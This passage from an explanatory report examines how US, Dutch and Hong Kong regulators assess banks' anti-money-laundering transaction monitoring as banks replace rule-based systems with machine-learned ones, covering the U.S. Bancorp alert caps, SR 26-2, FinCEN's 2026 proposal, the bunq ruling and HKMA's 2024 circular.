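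### The bank's position and the case for a limit

U.S. Bancorp (2018) expressed regret, accepted responsibility and pointed to new leadership, broader monitoring and a much larger compliance staff. The agreement barred the company from contradicting the *Statement of Facts*, and because the case was settled, no trial tested the authorities' account of the caps.

Limiting alerts can still be reasonable, because unread alerts don't help catch anyone and analysts with twice as many alerts will spend half as long on each. The bank's staff gave a similar reason for cutting the Security Blanket's quota. They said they wanted investigators to concentrate on the queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped its busiest queries, which makes this reason less convincing.

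US policy leaves some room for the argument. FFIEC says banks should not tailor the volume of alerts "solely" to existing staffing, which allows staffing to be one consideration. A rule FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let banks move resources from lower risks to higher ones. Under it, once a bank had properly established its programme, supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). U.S. Bank's caps would probably still count as a serious failure. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered as an example of such failures.

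A limit on reviews is easier to defend if the bank bases it on how likely the next review is to produce a report. A bank might reasonably stop when only 1 in 100 further reviews would produce one. U.S. Bank stopped at a point where about half of further reviews would have produced a report, on the queries it tested.

The bank could also have raised its staffing limit. If each of the 24,179 look-back alerts took two hours to investigate, and they represent half a year's work, the bank would have needed about 64 more investigators, each working six productive hours a day. That would have tripled the 2012 team, but by 2018 the bank had 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

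### Matching an unlawful baseline

A new anti-money-laundering officer, who arrived in July 2012, ordered the bank to end its fixed limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced the limit with score thresholds, which is how such a system normally works, but they chose thresholds that would reproduce the old limit of 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then stayed between 380 and 610. The change amounted to a small equivalence test in which the new setting matched its baseline, but prosecutors treated it as a continuation of the same failure.

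A learned system could have passed in the same way. A back-test in 2012 against the bank's own reports would have left out the cases that the caps had excluded. A model that missed all of those cases could therefore have scored 100% and still left the bank in breach of the law.

Showing that a new system performs as well as the old one doesn't show that it is adequate unless someone has established that the old one was. U.S. Bank had no independent evidence that its system, SearchSpace, was adequate. The OCC recommended in 2008 that the bank validate SearchSpace, and in 2010 objected that the person who had done so was not independent. As late as 2013, the employee who managed the system was still writing the validation and asking a colleague to sign it. The colleague was assured that signing did not mean validating anything.

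### The incentive not to measure

Much of the evidence against U.S. Bank came from its own efforts to find the cases it was missing. The below-threshold tests showed how often alerts it would otherwise have ignored led to reports, and memos about the tests showed who knew this. RegReport's *US Bancorp assessed $275 million in fines, $528 million forfeiture* (2018) quotes the OCC's statement that the additional reports from the look-back "constituted additional violations". A bank with the same caps and no tests would have missed just as many cases but left investigators with less evidence.

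The staff understood this. The employee who kept the true reason out of the minutes did so partly to protect himself and his supervisor. In December 2012, the new anti-money-laundering officer emailed an executive with concerns about the Western Union transfers, and the executive rebuked the officer for putting them in writing. The LaFontaine penalties made the personal risk clearer, because a subordinate's warning can later help show what a senior officer knew.

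The OCC's order required the bank to measure how well its system worked, so a bank that never tests can be at fault for that alone. FinCEN also treated the decision to stop testing as part of the misconduct. A bank is safest if it tests its system and fixes what the tests find. But if it can't or won't pay for the fix, a small test is less risky for it than a thorough one, and a supervisor may have trouble telling the two apart from outside. The same incentive discourages banks from trying a better system, which may reveal years of cases that the old one missed. US agencies partly addressed this problem later in 2018 with an assurance about gaps exposed by new technology.

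## United States agencies, 2018 to 2026: what a bank must show before and after the switch

In December 2018, the year of the U.S. Bank settlement, the Federal Reserve, the OCC, FinCEN, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration issued the *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* to make it safer for banks to test new monitoring systems. Over the next eight years, Congress and the agencies returned several times to the question of how a bank should test such a system, but they never set a standard for how well it has to perform.

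### What the 2018 statement promised

The statement mainly concerns pilots, in which a bank tries a new method alongside its existing process. The agencies promised not to criticize a bank just because its pilot failed, and said that a pilot that exposed gaps in the bank's compliance programme would not necessarily lead to supervisory action. If an AI-based monitoring system finds suspicious activity that the existing process would have missed, the agencies "will not automatically assume that the banks' existing processes are deficient" and will assess the existing process "independent of the results of the pilot program".

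Suppose the invented bank runs both systems in parallel and finds the 150 suspicious cases that only the learned system caught. An examiner would still judge the rules as if the pilot had never happened, by asking whether they suit the bank's risks, how the bank chose the thresholds and whether it has enough analysts. This is reasonable, because if the pilot's findings counted against the rules, a bank could safely run one only if it expected the new system to perform poorly.

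### Where the protection ends

The words "automatically" and "necessarily" still allow the agencies to act. If the invented bank had capped its alerts as U.S. Bank did, an examiner could penalize it for the caps. The bank must also report the 150 new cases, because the statement did not suspend any legal duty. The agencies did not say whether a bank that finds such cases must search its older records for more.

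The assurance covers cases that a new system finds, but not cases that it misses and the old system caught. At the invented bank, the learned system misses 50 cases that the rules caught. Analysts still see those cases while both systems are running. Once the bank switches off the rules, it is responsible for missing them under its ordinary duty to monitor adequately. The agencies let the bank's management decide when a new approach is "sufficiently developed to replace or augment" the existing one.

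Neither the Department of Justice nor New York's banking supervisor signed the statement. It also offers little protection to a bank that tests its existing rules by ordinary means. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests did not pilot anything new, so banks still have an incentive to avoid that kind of testing.

### New York: testing and a yearly signature

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises state-chartered banks, the New York branches of foreign banks and some other financial firms. Its transaction monitoring regulation, Part 504, took effect in January 2017 and requires "end-to-end, pre- and post-implementation testing" of a firm's monitoring programme. Where relevant, the tests must cover governance, the mapping of data into the monitoring system, the coding of transactions, the logic that produces alerts, model validation, and the programme's inputs and outputs.

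This list covers failures that a comparison of alerts would miss. At U.S. Bank, a nationally chartered bank to which Part 504 does not apply, some Western Union transfers never entered the monitoring software. Two systems fed the same incomplete data would both have missed them, so a parallel run would have shown no difference between them. Tracing transactions from the branch to the software could have revealed the gap.

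After the launch, the firm must keep analysing whether its detection scenarios, thresholds and assumptions are still relevant. By 15 April each year, its board or senior officers must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years. Keeping an old system too long can also be a violation. In August 2022 the department fined Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading firm, $30 million for failings in anti-money-laundering controls, cybersecurity and consumer protection. The department found that the firm had been too slow to replace a manual monitoring system it had outgrown and should not have certified compliance for 2019.

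The department's 2015 draft would have forbidden firms to change their monitoring to file fewer reports, or because they lacked the staff to review the alerts. This ban would have covered U.S. Bank's caps if the state had supervised the bank, but it would also have made it risky for firms to justify a learned system by the labour it saves. The final regulation dropped the ban and instead requires firms to document the weaknesses they identify and their plans to fix them.

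Part 504 applies to both manual and automated monitoring. It doesn't specify what test results a new system must achieve, and it doesn't require a firm to compare the new system with the one it replaces.

### The testing rule that Congress ordered

Congress came closer to asking for a comparison in section 6209 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The section requires the Treasury to issue a rule on how financial institutions test their compliance technology. The standards in that rule "may include" criteria for when and how to consider "risk-based testing against existing processes", so the comparison with the old system is optional. They may also cover when some other form of risk management would be more appropriate.

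Congress also suggested testing before and after implementation, and requiring firms to disclose their system configurations and algorithms to FinCEN and their supervisor on request. Under such a rule, supervisors could have decided which changes needed a parallel run and which needed only a back-test.

The Treasury appears never to have issued it. In April 2026, more than five years after the act, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule to implement a different section of the act, 6101. The proposal keeps the general requirement for independent testing of a compliance programme but sets no standards for testing monitoring technology.

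### Model validation as banks practised it

Without a testing rule, banks relied largely on model validation, in which people sufficiently independent of a model's developers check whether it works as intended. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on this in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered models of all kinds, including those that price investments and predict loan losses, and divided validation into three parts.

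A review of conceptual soundness examines a model's design and the evidence behind it. At the invented bank, a reviewer would ask why the developers chose certain customer features and where the labelled cases came from. If nearly all those cases began as alerts from the old rules, the reviewer should ask why the developers expect the model to recognise laundering the rules never flagged.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still works as customers, products and data change. The invented bank's learned system normally raises 8,000 alerts. If the number fell to 3,000 after a software update, staff would need to find out whether suspicious activity had declined or a data feed had broken. The 2011 guidance also included benchmarking, or comparing the model's output with that of an alternative, in ongoing monitoring.

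Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. For laundering, a bank mostly has to compare the output with its analysts' verdicts instead, plus whatever it finds below the alert threshold. This makes outcomes analysis the weakest of the three parts here, although it comes closest to measuring missed cases.

For revisions to an existing model, the 2011 guidance went further and described testing the original and revised versions against the same outcomes. If the revised version "does not outperform the original model", the bank should expect to make more changes, or even redesign the model, before replacing the original. This is stricter than a non-inferiority test, which allows the new system to be slightly worse. But the agencies wrote it for adjustments to models whose forecasts can be checked, so a bank replacing its money-laundering detection rules with a machine-learned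 system could only apply it by analogy.

Suppose the invented bank's learned system caught 395 suspicious cases where the rules caught 400, but raised 12,000 fewer alerts. The bank would have to reject the system if it measured performance only by cases caught, but the system might well outperform the rules if the bank also counted the analysts' time saved. The guidance did not settle which measure to use.

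In April 2021 the three agencies published the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems Supporting BSA/AML Compliance*, which explained how the general guidance on model risk related to anti-money-laundering systems. They said the guidance did not have the force of law and that banks could use some or all of its principles. A simple tool that flagged transactions on a single factor might not be a model, but a bank had to manage the risks of its monitoring soundly whether it called the system a model, a tool or an application. Together with FinCEN and the credit union regulator, the agencies also asked for comments on how well the principles suited anti-money-laundering controls.

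### What the April 2026 guidance kept and dropped

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced both documents. The Federal Reserve attached the new text to SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter to its supervisory staff.

| | 2011 guidance and 2021 statement | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts of validation | Conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis | The same three |
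| Review of models in use | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Original and revised model tested against the same outcomes | Described as an important test | Not mentioned |
| Rule-based monitoring | Could count as a model | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins it |
| Advice specific to laundering systems | The 2021 statement | None |

Under the guidance, a bank should still validate a model before first using it in most cases. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should pay closer attention to the model's limitations, for instance by restricting its use. The guidance also retains "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. Banks should also validate models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

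The guidance covers a learned system that scores customers, but it does not cover the sample filter for $30,000 in cash over 15 days, which is a fixed condition with no statistical theory behind it. Such a filter can be borderline, because a bank may have used statistics to choose its threshold, and the exclusion depends on whether statistical theory underlies the rule's "design or use". In the plainest case, the bank would validate the new system and compare it with a baseline that needed no validation under the guidance. The rules are still subject to anti-money-laundering law and to independent testing of the whole programme, which may or may not examine how much the rules miss.

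SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". This definition doesn't fit money laundering well, because most of the harm from a missed case falls on people outside the bank. The guidance partly makes up for this by treating models that help meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others, so a monitoring model should receive fairly rigorous review.

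Following the guidance is largely up to the bank. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The difference is small in practice because, under a footnote in SR 26-2, supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank can therefore skip a validation without penalty until something goes wrong, but it may then need the evidence that the validation would have provided.

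The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

### Which AI systems the guidance covers

SR 26-2 excludes only generative AI, which produces material such as written text, and agentic AI, a term usually applied to systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A footnote gives the reason, that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", and applies the guidance's principles to "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), repeats the exclusion but leaves out the sentence on other AI, so a reader of the bulletin alone could easily miss that the principles apply to it. Some summaries of SR 26-2 say that it covers AI, and others say that it does not.

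SR 26-2 therefore covers a learned system that gives each customer a suspicion score, but not a language model that reads the resulting alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless, even though closing alerts can only add missed cases. A bank could use both in one process and have guidance for only the first half. Under SR 26-2, the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for excluded systems. In April the OCC said the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

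### FinCEN's test of an effective programme

FinCEN's April proposal, published a week before SR 26-2, covers a bank's whole compliance programme. It would legally require the programme to be "effective", but would define that by how the bank designs and runs it. A bank would first have to establish a programme with risk-based controls, independent testing, staff training and a responsible officer in the United States. It would then have to maintain the programme by implementing it "in all material respects". The proposal doesn't set a share of suspicious activity that the bank would have to catch. Several commenters on a 2024 proposal had asked FinCEN to clarify that an effective programme need not be perfect.

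The distinction between establishing and implementing a programme affects whether regulators could act when a new system misses cases. FinCEN and the bank's supervisor could act against any failure to establish a proper programme. Once a bank has established one, they could take enforcement or other significant action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it, not for isolated or technical failures. Criminal liability would not change, so prosecutors could still bring a case like the one against U.S. Bank.

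Suppose the 50 cases that the invented bank loses are scattered across customers and types of payment. The bank could plausibly call these isolated misses. If all 50 are foreign wire transfers because the new system does not receive that data, the failure looks systemic. As an example of such a failure, FinCEN cites monitoring systems "failing to capture material volumes or types of transactions". If the bank reports only the net change in cases caught, its supervisor cannot tell the two situations apart.

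The proposal is less clear about how it would treat a learned system that receives all the data but scores it badly. FinCEN associates design with establishing a programme, where its powers are wider, but its examples of poor implementation include gaps in risk assessment that cause a programme to miss higher risks. A bank with a poorly designed model would therefore have good reason to argue that the failure was in implementation.

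FinCEN would also consider what the bank knew. It expects banks to learn of problems from independent tests, examiners' comments, reports on backlogs and their own staff. A bank that does not reasonably address such warnings would risk significant action. If testing shows that a type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk, FinCEN would not consider the programme reasonably designed. Adopting new technology to reduce risk may also require the bank to update its risk assessment.

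### Credit for using new tools

FinCEN's proposal would not require any particular technology, and the agency accepts that new tools may not suit smaller institutions. In explaining the proposal, FinCEN says that institutions that experiment responsibly will face no additional risk of significant action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". As in 2018, this protects institutions for trying a new system, but not for cases the system later misses.

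The proposed rule would also give banks some credit for innovation. When deciding whether to act against a bank, or reviewing a supervisor's plan to do so, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had advanced the government's priorities on financial crime. That could include using AI effectively, provided its "demonstrable outputs" were evidence of an effective programme. Supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views before taking significant action under authority delegated by FinCEN.

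Buying a learned system would therefore not be enough, though FinCEN does not specify which outputs count. The director would also consider whether the bank had given highly useful information to the police or national security agencies. A bank might do well on this measure with a system that catches fewer suspicious cases overall but more of those that investigators care about. This measure is close to the Wolfsberg Group's position and quite different from a test of whether missed cases have increased.

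The comment period closed on 9 June, but FinCEN appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. In September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a notice for a sponsored seminar, still told banks how to prepare "before a final rule is issued". The Federal Reserve did not join the other bank regulators' joint proposal, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* (2026). The Fed's own July version also emphasises "systemic" over "isolated" flaws, according to Campbell's *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* (2026). On 17 November, FinCEN proposed a separate rule on customer due diligence, which covers what banks must find out about their customers, according to the FDIC (2026).

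### Did the old guidance hold banks back?

One argument for lighter guidance is that a bank adopting a learned system might have to document its design and pay for an independent review every year. If examiners then found fault with the paperwork, the bank could be worse off than if it had kept its rules. In 2021, institutions told FinCEN they were worried that supervisors would expect them to apply the general model guidance to laundering controls. In its 2026 proposal, FinCEN agreed that this approach "may be overly burdensome and ill-fitted" to the risks of illicit finance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained in October 2025 of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in the supervision of laundering controls.

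These complaints show what institutions and officials disliked about the system, but not how many banks kept their old rules because of it. The 2011 guidance could apply to a complicated set of rules as well as to a machine-learned system, so keeping the rules did not always avoid the burden. Banks also had other reasons to hesitate, including the cost of new software and the fear of finding years of missed cases.

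The agencies cited 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for SR 26-2. They argued that a practice that works at one bank may not suit another that faces different risks or uses the same model differently. FinCEN similarly believes that banks know their customers and risks better than regulators do. Under its proposal, examiners would check whether a bank's decisions followed from a reasonable risk assessment, and would not substitute their own judgement for the bank's.

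Critics see a loss of clarity. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* objects that FinCEN's proposal relies on imprecise terms such as "reasonably designed" and "in all material respects", and that FinCEN repeatedly asks the public whether they need clarifying. SR 26-2 similarly refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds" without suggesting what they should be. One bank might run both systems for six months and investigate every alert, while another might check only whether its new system finds last year's reported cases. Both could describe their systems as validated, and their supervisors would have no common figure for comparing them.

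The agencies argue that banks differ, which is a good reason to allow different methods and thresholds but a weaker reason to have no common reporting. A supervisor could let each bank choose its own test and still require every bank that retires its rules to report how many and what kinds of previously caught cases the new system misses. Section 6209 already authorizes the Treasury to write such a requirement.

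## bunq against the Dutch central bank, 2022: who has to prove that a method works

When a bank and its supervisor disagree about a monitoring method and neither has good figures on what the method misses, the outcome depends largely on which of them has to prove its case. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, ruled on such a dispute between bunq, an app-based online bank in Amsterdam, and De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank. It put the burden of proof on the central bank.

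### From the examination to the appeal

In November 2018 the central bank examined how bunq analysed its exposure to financial crime, and concluded that it was breaking several provisions of the Dutch anti-money-laundering act. On 18 July 2019 it issued an instruction, a formal order to follow a set course of action until the violations ended. The instruction covered these duties:

- establishing why customers wanted an account
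- monitoring their transactions
- checking where their money came from
- identifying the people who ultimately own a business customer
- taking extra care with politically exposed persons, who hold prominent public positions and carry a higher risk of corruption

It also required an outside party to validate that bunq had carried out the instruction, and a statement from the bank's management.

The central bank rejected bunq's objection on 11 February 2020, and bunq went to the district court in Rotterdam. On 5 February 2021 the court annulled only the part of the rejection that concerned validation, according to the chronology in the central bank's later decision to fine bunq, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025). Both sides appealed, and the Tribunal ruled on 18 October 2022 (ECLI:NL:CBB:2022:707). A bunq press release (2022) says that the bank had gone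 to court "earlier this year", but by then the Rotterdam judgment was 20 months old.

In July 2020, before the courts had ruled, the central bank began checking whether bunq had followed the instruction. In August it imposed two fines.

### The regular user profile

Dutch law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of a customer relationship. The bank must then keep checking that transactions fit the customer's risk profile and what it knows about the customer. The obvious way to establish the purpose is to ask the customer. A new customer might say the account is for a monthly salary of €2,500 and household spending. If €20,000 then arrives from abroad, the bank can compare the payment with that answer.

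bunq assumed what most new retail customers would use their accounts for, instead of asking each of them. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, describes how this worked. The bank used data analysis and artificial intelligence to identify a large group of customers who used their accounts in much the same way and, according to the bank, posed a low risk of money laundering. From this group it derived a "regular user profile" with limits on regular use. It assigned that profile to new retail customers and continuously checked whether they still fitted it. When someone stopped fitting, the bank asked questions and changed the profile if necessary.

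Another law firm's note, Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, gives examples of the limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. The bank would not question a 30-year-old who makes 60 payments a month and keeps €2,000 in the account, but it would ask why if the balance rose to €14,000. If the customer had sold a car, for example, the profile could stay the same.

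These limits look a lot like ordinary rules. A balance above €10,000 puts a customer outside the profile, much as $30,000 in cash triggers the American sample filter. In bunq's case, an analysis of customer data helped determine what counted as regular.

### The objection to an assumed profile

The central bank argued that bunq had not established the purpose of these accounts at all, because it had obtained no specific information from the customer. In the central bank's view, bunq learned what an account was for only by watching the transactions after the relationship had begun. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the central bank wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly what the account was for.

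The central bank objected to bunq's monitoring because it applied a single expectation to retail customers. Monitoring compares a customer's behaviour with what the bank expects, so the central bank thought bunq could not properly tell whether a particular customer's transactions were unusual.

A student might let a launderer use their account. It handles 100 payments a month and €8,000 passes through it, but the balance never exceeds €4,000. All three figures are within the example limits, so the shared profile would miss the case on those limits alone, although bunq's actual checks may have covered more. If the student had told the bank at the start to expect €900 a month from a part-time job, the €8,000 would have stood out.

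Asking customers also has a weakness, because they can lie. Someone who opens an account to launder money can claim a salary large enough to explain the planned payments. Asking helps more with people who answer honestly and are recruited later, or who lie carelessly. Whether the central bank's approach or bunq's would miss more launderers depends largely on how many there are of each kind.

### How the Tribunal reasoned

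The act sets open standards, which prescribe the result a bank must achieve and leave the method to the bank. bunq had to research each customer well enough to assess the risks of serving them. The Tribunal held that a reasoned assumption could be a sufficient basis for that assessment. Bird & Bird report that bunq assigned each account a purpose at the start and used monitoring to check whether that purpose needed adjusting, so the Tribunal did not accept that bunq established the purpose only after monitoring the account.

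The Tribunal also gave weight to bunq's detailed explanation of how its method worked and why it limited the risk of money laundering. In its summary of the ruling, which Vixio's *'A Historic Day'* (2022) quotes, the Tribunal wrote that the law "does not prescribe exactly how banks must screen their customers". The central bank had not proved that the method broke the law.

The central bank had said that monitoring was inadequate because the profile was inadequate. By accepting the profile, the Tribunal settled most of the argument about monitoring as well. It found that the central bank had not proved a monitoring violation either, and it did not need to decide how much laundering the system caught.

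When bunq updated the files of existing business customers, it worked out the purpose of their accounts from information it already held, but the central bank wanted it to ask them. The Tribunal found no such requirement in the act, and the central bank had not made clear why the extra questions were necessary. The central bank's complaint about monitoring these customers failed for the same reason.

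### What bunq lost

The outcome was mixed. The Dutch central bank's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), which rejects bunq's objection to a separate fine from the same year, explains how the central bank reads the 2022 judgment, citing specific paragraphs.

| Point in dispute | Tribunal's finding |
|---|---|
| Purpose and nature of the customer relationship | Violation not proved |
| Transaction monitoring | Violation not proved |
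| Related duty under the general prudential rules | Violation not proved |
| Source of customers' funds | Violation proved |
| Politically exposed persons | Violation proved |
| Ultimate owners of business customers | Violation proved |
| Outside validation and management statement | Not necessary to end the proven violations |

Allen & Overy's note and much of the press coverage leave out the finding on ultimate owners, but the central bank listed it on the day of the ruling.

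The finding on source of funds shows how a supervisor can win under an open standard. The central bank cites that part of the judgment as an example: a bank should ask further questions if a customer's payslip shows a salary out of proportion to the customer's transactions. If the bank doesn't ask, the supervisor can identify the failure without settling which research method is best. The central bank also reads the judgment as confirming that it may, if it gives reasons, fault a bank for wrong assessments that keep the bank from achieving the required result.

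So the bank could assume at first that a customer was ordinary, but it had to investigate when the evidence suggested otherwise. The source-of-funds duty is in the same provision of the act as transaction monitoring, so a bank whose system raised all the right alerts could still violate that provision by failing to follow them up.

The ruling also led to cuts in the 2020 fines, first by the central bank in December 2022 and then by the Rotterdam court in August 2023. The total fell from almost €900,000 to €375,000 and then to €128,000, according to DutchNews.nl's *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023). The court reduced the fines partly because the proceedings had taken so long and partly because bunq had been made to pay for an independent review that later proved unnecessary. It still confirmed violations in several customer files.

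### Did the court approve AI monitoring?

News reports and bunq itself gave the ruling a simpler meaning. The DutchNews.nl headline, *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022), is correct in a narrow sense, since the instruction could no longer stop bunq from using its profile. But the article also says the central bank had banned AI screening, and bunq (2022) wrote to its users that the court had "ruled firmly in favor of our technology-driven philosophy". A reader could easily conclude that judges had compared AI with rules and preferred AI.

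No detection rate, estimate of missed cases or comparison with another system appears in either law firm's commentary, in the Tribunal's summary as quoted by Vixio, or in the central bank's later account. bunq's court papers may have contained such figures, but the reasoning in these accounts doesn't depend on any. The Tribunal asked whether the act required banks to question every customer, and whether the central bank had shown that bunq could not assess its customers' risks without doing so.

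The alternative to bunq's method was a questionnaire, not a rule-based monitoring system. In bunq's words, this reporting by account holders rested on "the honesty of fraudsters". In its objection to the 2025 fine, bunq said its own monitoring in 2021 and 2022 still combined rules with machine learning.

A month before the ruling, the central bank published *Van herstel naar balans* (2022) (*From recovery to balance*), a report on the fight against money laundering with a section on smarter transaction monitoring. According to a letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry, the central bank wanted to give banks more room to use machine learning for monitoring and for classifying customers by risk, provided they had safeguards for privacy and transparency and against discrimination. In its press release, bunq presented the report as a change of policy. It may have been one,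 but it also shows that by October 2022 bunq and the central bank disagreed less about the technology than about whether it could replace asking customers for information.

Finding that a violation was not proved is much weaker than finding that the method works. The central bank's news items blur this distinction slightly. In Dutch, *Reactie op uitspraak CBb in zaak bunq* (2022) says that the Tribunal considered some violations "niet bewezen", or not proved. The English version, *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), refers to "insufficient substantiation", which might suggest that the violations were real but poorly documented.

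bunq could have compared the two methods by asking 100,000 new customers what their accounts were for, then running its monitoring twice on the same transactions, once against the shared profile and once against the customers' answers. Analysts would have investigated the alerts from both runs. If the first run had caught 15 suspicious customers that the second missed, and the second had caught 5 that the first missed, the shared profile would have been ahead by 10, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 19. That would have been modest evidence for bunq's approach, and the reverse result would have given the central bank something like the proof it lacked. bunq would have had to ask the questions it wanted to avoid, but it could have limited them to a single round with a sample of customers.

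### Reactions

Ali Niknam, bunq's founder and chief executive, said that the bank had made history and that the court had paved the way for progress. Consultants who spoke to Vixio mostly agreed. One of them, Andrew Quinn of PAT Fintech, called the decision "quite possibly a seminal event" for the adoption of compliance technology. DutchNews.nl reported that the financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* considered the ruling groundbreaking because judges rarely rule against a regulator and few banks are willing to take such a dispute to the highest court.

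The central bank stressed the violations it had proved. It said it would study what the ruling meant for its supervision and take the ruling into account when discussing technology with banks. Allen & Overy warned that the central bank might still take a conservative view. When it fined bunq in 2025, at least, the central bank judged the results in individual customer files and expressly did not judge the design of bunq's system.

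In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the finance minister declined to give a view on a specific case and left the consequences for supervision to the central bank. Members of parliament had asked for a uniform policy that set out firms' legal duties without open standards, which would have changed the dispute.

### Where the burden should lie

The strongest reason for putting the burden on the supervisor is that parliament chose an open standard, which prescribes a result and leaves the method open. If the central bank could forbid a method merely because it was unconvinced, banks would in practice have to follow the central bank's preferences, which parliament never enacted. An unconvinced supervisor may also be wrong. Bird & Bird argue that what a bank learns from a customer's transactions is usually much more accurate than what the customer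 says in advance. That is plausible for a customer with years of payments, but harder to accept for one who opened an account yesterday.

Supervisors are also difficult to challenge. Most banks settle, because the supervisor will still oversee them afterwards. A columnist on the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week argues that financial supervisors work without much outside control, and welcomes newcomers who take them to court. Even a bank that wins can spend years under an order that should not have been made in that form, as bunq did. If the bank also had to prove that its method worked, a strict reading of that requirement would make it impossible to meet, since no bank can show that it misses nothing.

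The bank has nearly all the evidence. It holds the transactions, knows how the model was built and can test it on a copy of the data. The central bank can demand files, but the file of a customer who never triggered an alert may contain little to examine. Random sampling takes a supervisor at least as much work as it takes a bank. When a fact takes this much work to establish, whoever has to prove it will often lose, whether or not the method works.

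The burden of proof also affects what banks choose to find out. American authorities could prove their case against U.S. Bank largely because the bank had measured what its monitoring missed. If a Dutch bank has never run such tests, its supervisor has much less evidence to use. The people harmed by undetected laundering have no part in the proceedings.

Dutch law puts some of the burden of proof on the firm. In a case reported in the legal case note *Noot onder CBb 20 juli 2017* (2017), the Tribunal held that the central bank may generally assume that a firm has shown its inspectors everything relevant in a customer's file. A firm that later produces more documents has to make it plausible that they already existed, because only the firm can know what was in its files.

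The same reasoning would support asking a bank for evidence that its monitoring works, while still requiring the supervisor to prove a violation before imposing a sanction. In bunq's case a detailed explanation was enough. A stricter rule would also require test results, such as a review of customers who stayed within the profile. The law could require such tests without prescribing the monitoring method, whereas the EU prescribes the method for checks on air passengers. If banks had a duty to test, like the one in the EU's draft guidelines on monitoring, a supervisor could act against a bank for running no tests, without first proving how many cases the bank had missed.

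## Hong Kong, 2021 to 2026: a supervisor that asks banks to move away from rules

In the bunq case, the Dutch central bank had to prove that a bank's chosen method fell short. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), by contrast, told banks in September 2024 that AI-based monitoring had proved better than rules, and asked those with significant operations in the territory to study whether they could adopt it.

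### How HKMA came to prefer learned systems

HKMA began by collecting banks' experiences. In 2019 it surveyed the industry with the consultancy Deloitte and found that about a third of 196 respondents used at least one of eight newer technologies, such as machine learning and cloud computing. *AML/CFT Regtech* (2021) then described projects at six banks. HKMA called the report "not meant to be prescriptive" and warned that more sophisticated technology does not necessarily make a bank's controls more effective. Among banks that had been exploring machine learning for monitoring and screening, 77% were using or testing it, or had firm plans to. Banks judged their projects mainly by risk reduction, cost and the effect on customers, and the report's chapter on measuring success includes no measure of missed cases.

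A second volume, HKMA's *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023), described banks using models to sort alerts and close some of them. HKMA's *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Financing of Terrorism (AML/CFT) Surveillance Capability Enhancement Project* (2024), a February letter to banks, said that changes in its supervision had helped them shift their focus from compliance towards "effectiveness and outcomes". It also promised guidance on AI in monitoring.

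The guidance came in April with a review of how banks design and test their monitoring, HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). HKMA still called rule-based systems "an essential element" of a bank's controls. In the covering letter, *Thematic Review of Transaction Monitoring Systems and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), HKMA told banks to optimise their systems but did not say which technology to use.

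For this review, the HKMA rebuilt banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those the banks' own software produced. Most of the rules worked as intended. The test could show whether the software applied the rules correctly, but not whether the rules caught laundering. It would also be hard to repeat for a learned system, which has no written list of conditions to rebuild it from.

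Five months later, HKMA went much further in a circular to all banks, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities* (2024). It wrote that AI-based systems "have proved to be more effective and efficient" than conventional rules, and asked banks with significant operations in Hong Kong to give "due consideration" to adopting them. Each of these banks had to carry out a feasibility study based on its current and likely future risks, draw up an implementation plan from the results, have its board approve both, and submit them by the end of March 2025. HKMA offered a support team, an outside consultant and a test environment, but did not order any bank to adopt AI or switch off its rules.

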